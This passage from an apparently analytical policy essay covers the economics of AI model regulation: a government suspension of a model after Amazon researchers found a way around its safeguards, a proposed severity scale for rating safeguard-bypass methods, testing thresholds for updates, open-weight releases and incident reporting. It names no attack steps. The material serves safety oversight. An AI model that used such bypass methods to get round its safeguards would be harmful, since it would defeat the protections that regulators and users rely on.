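- help to develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

#### What the suspension teaches developers

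Eighteen days without sales would cost the developer in the running example about $129 million, less than the $180 million gap, so even a developer certain of such a suspension would still release first. Early testing becomes worthwhile only if the suspension lasts until the test is complete or permanently drives away customers.

Anthropic lost its sales even though it had tested the model and given the government access. A penalty that falls on tested and untested models alike does little to reward testing. The episode still gives developers a reason to search harder for ways around their safeguards before somebody else demonstrates one to officials, but it also makes them more cautious about sharing what they find.

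Kessler described a more useful threat in July, when he said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review in the June executive order. That ties the penalty to skipping the review, although developers still can't tell how likely a penalty is. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Restricting a model at that stage disrupts fewer people because most customers haven't started using it.

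Clear rules about which flaws justify a suspension would help too. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates each method of bypassing safeguards on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker would need to use it, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion. A regulator would want to do its own scoring, since developers have an interest in low scores.

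### Updates, new tools and new uses

As E-Ferol showed, a familiar product can become dangerous when its manufacturer changes it, and AI models change much more often than drugs. After a model passes its tests, its developer might let it run programs or control a browser, and a customer might retrain it for a special purpose and unintentionally weaken its safeguards. Somebody may also find a use that no tester thought of.

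Fully testing every update would be impractical because, at $20 million a week, it would take 40% of the developer's annual margin in the running example. OpenAI's proposal calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Any threshold gives developers an incentive to split a large change into several small ones, so the regulator should compare each version with the last one it tested rather than with the previous release.

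Larger updates are a good time to require testing before release, because the developer can keep selling the old version during the test. If an update would raise the developer's weekly margin from $50 million to $55 million, a four-week delay costs it $20 million instead of $200 million. The direct cost of testing brings the total to $40 million, which equals the developer's own expected benefit from the test if the update is as risky as a new model. The developer would then need almost no reward for testing. It would lose more from the delay if a rival's new model was drawing customers away from the old version.

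### Weights that anyone can download

Neither the developer nor the government can fully withdraw a model once its weights have been published. People who have downloaded the weights can keep running the model and can retrain it to remove the safeguards. A suspension would stop only new downloads from official sites. Export law is little help because it makes an exception for software that is already widely available.

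If a model is tested after its weights are made public, the results can be used to warn hospitals or network operators about a danger, but not to make the model safer. In the running example, a test during the first four weeks would prevent $406 million of expected harm if the developer could repair or withdraw the model, but might prevent almost none if the weights are public. The calculation that favoured releasing first no longer applies, so society should be willing to wait for the test.

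The developer could still earn money while it waited by selling access to the model through its own servers for a month. It could test the model during that time and publish the weights only if the results were good. With this kind of provisional release, the developer could still withdraw the model until the tests were finished. The federal review reportedly exempts open models, although testing before release matters most for them.

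### Reporting harm after release

Some dangers will get past any test, so regulators also need reports of harm that occurs in use. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes adverse-event reporting, in which a government body collects reports of specified incidents and near misses in one place. The FDA relied on such reports when it acted against unapproved quinine. The system's designers would have to decide which events count, who must report them and how soon, what a report contains, who may see it, and what penalties or protections apply.

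Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a few clearly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. If the requirement were too broad, companies might comply superficially or send the regulator too many useless reports. Even a narrow requirement is hard to define. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents must be reported.

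Incident reporting is cheaper than licensing and doesn't delay a release, so it appeals to small agencies. It works best for frequent, visible harms, such as fraud or attempted break-ins, where early reports can prevent later cases. Evaluators can also use the reports to decide what to test next. But for a rare catastrophe, the first report may come too late. Near misses could give some warning of a biological attack, but usually only the developer would see them, in its records of user prompts. If the model's weights are public, the developer doesn't have those records either.

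Developers also have reasons not to report near misses. If reporting one carries a 10% risk of an 18-day suspension, it costs the developer in the example about $13 million in expected sales, not counting any lawsuits. If the government has a 20% chance of discovering a concealed incident, the fine for concealment would have to be about $65 million to make reporting worthwhile. A smaller fine would be enough if the government promised not to suspend a model over a problem that the developer reports and fixes promptly. The government could also accept reports from customers and outside researchers, who don't lose sales by reporting. For example, the findings that led to Fable 5's suspension came from Amazon's researchers, not Anthropic's.
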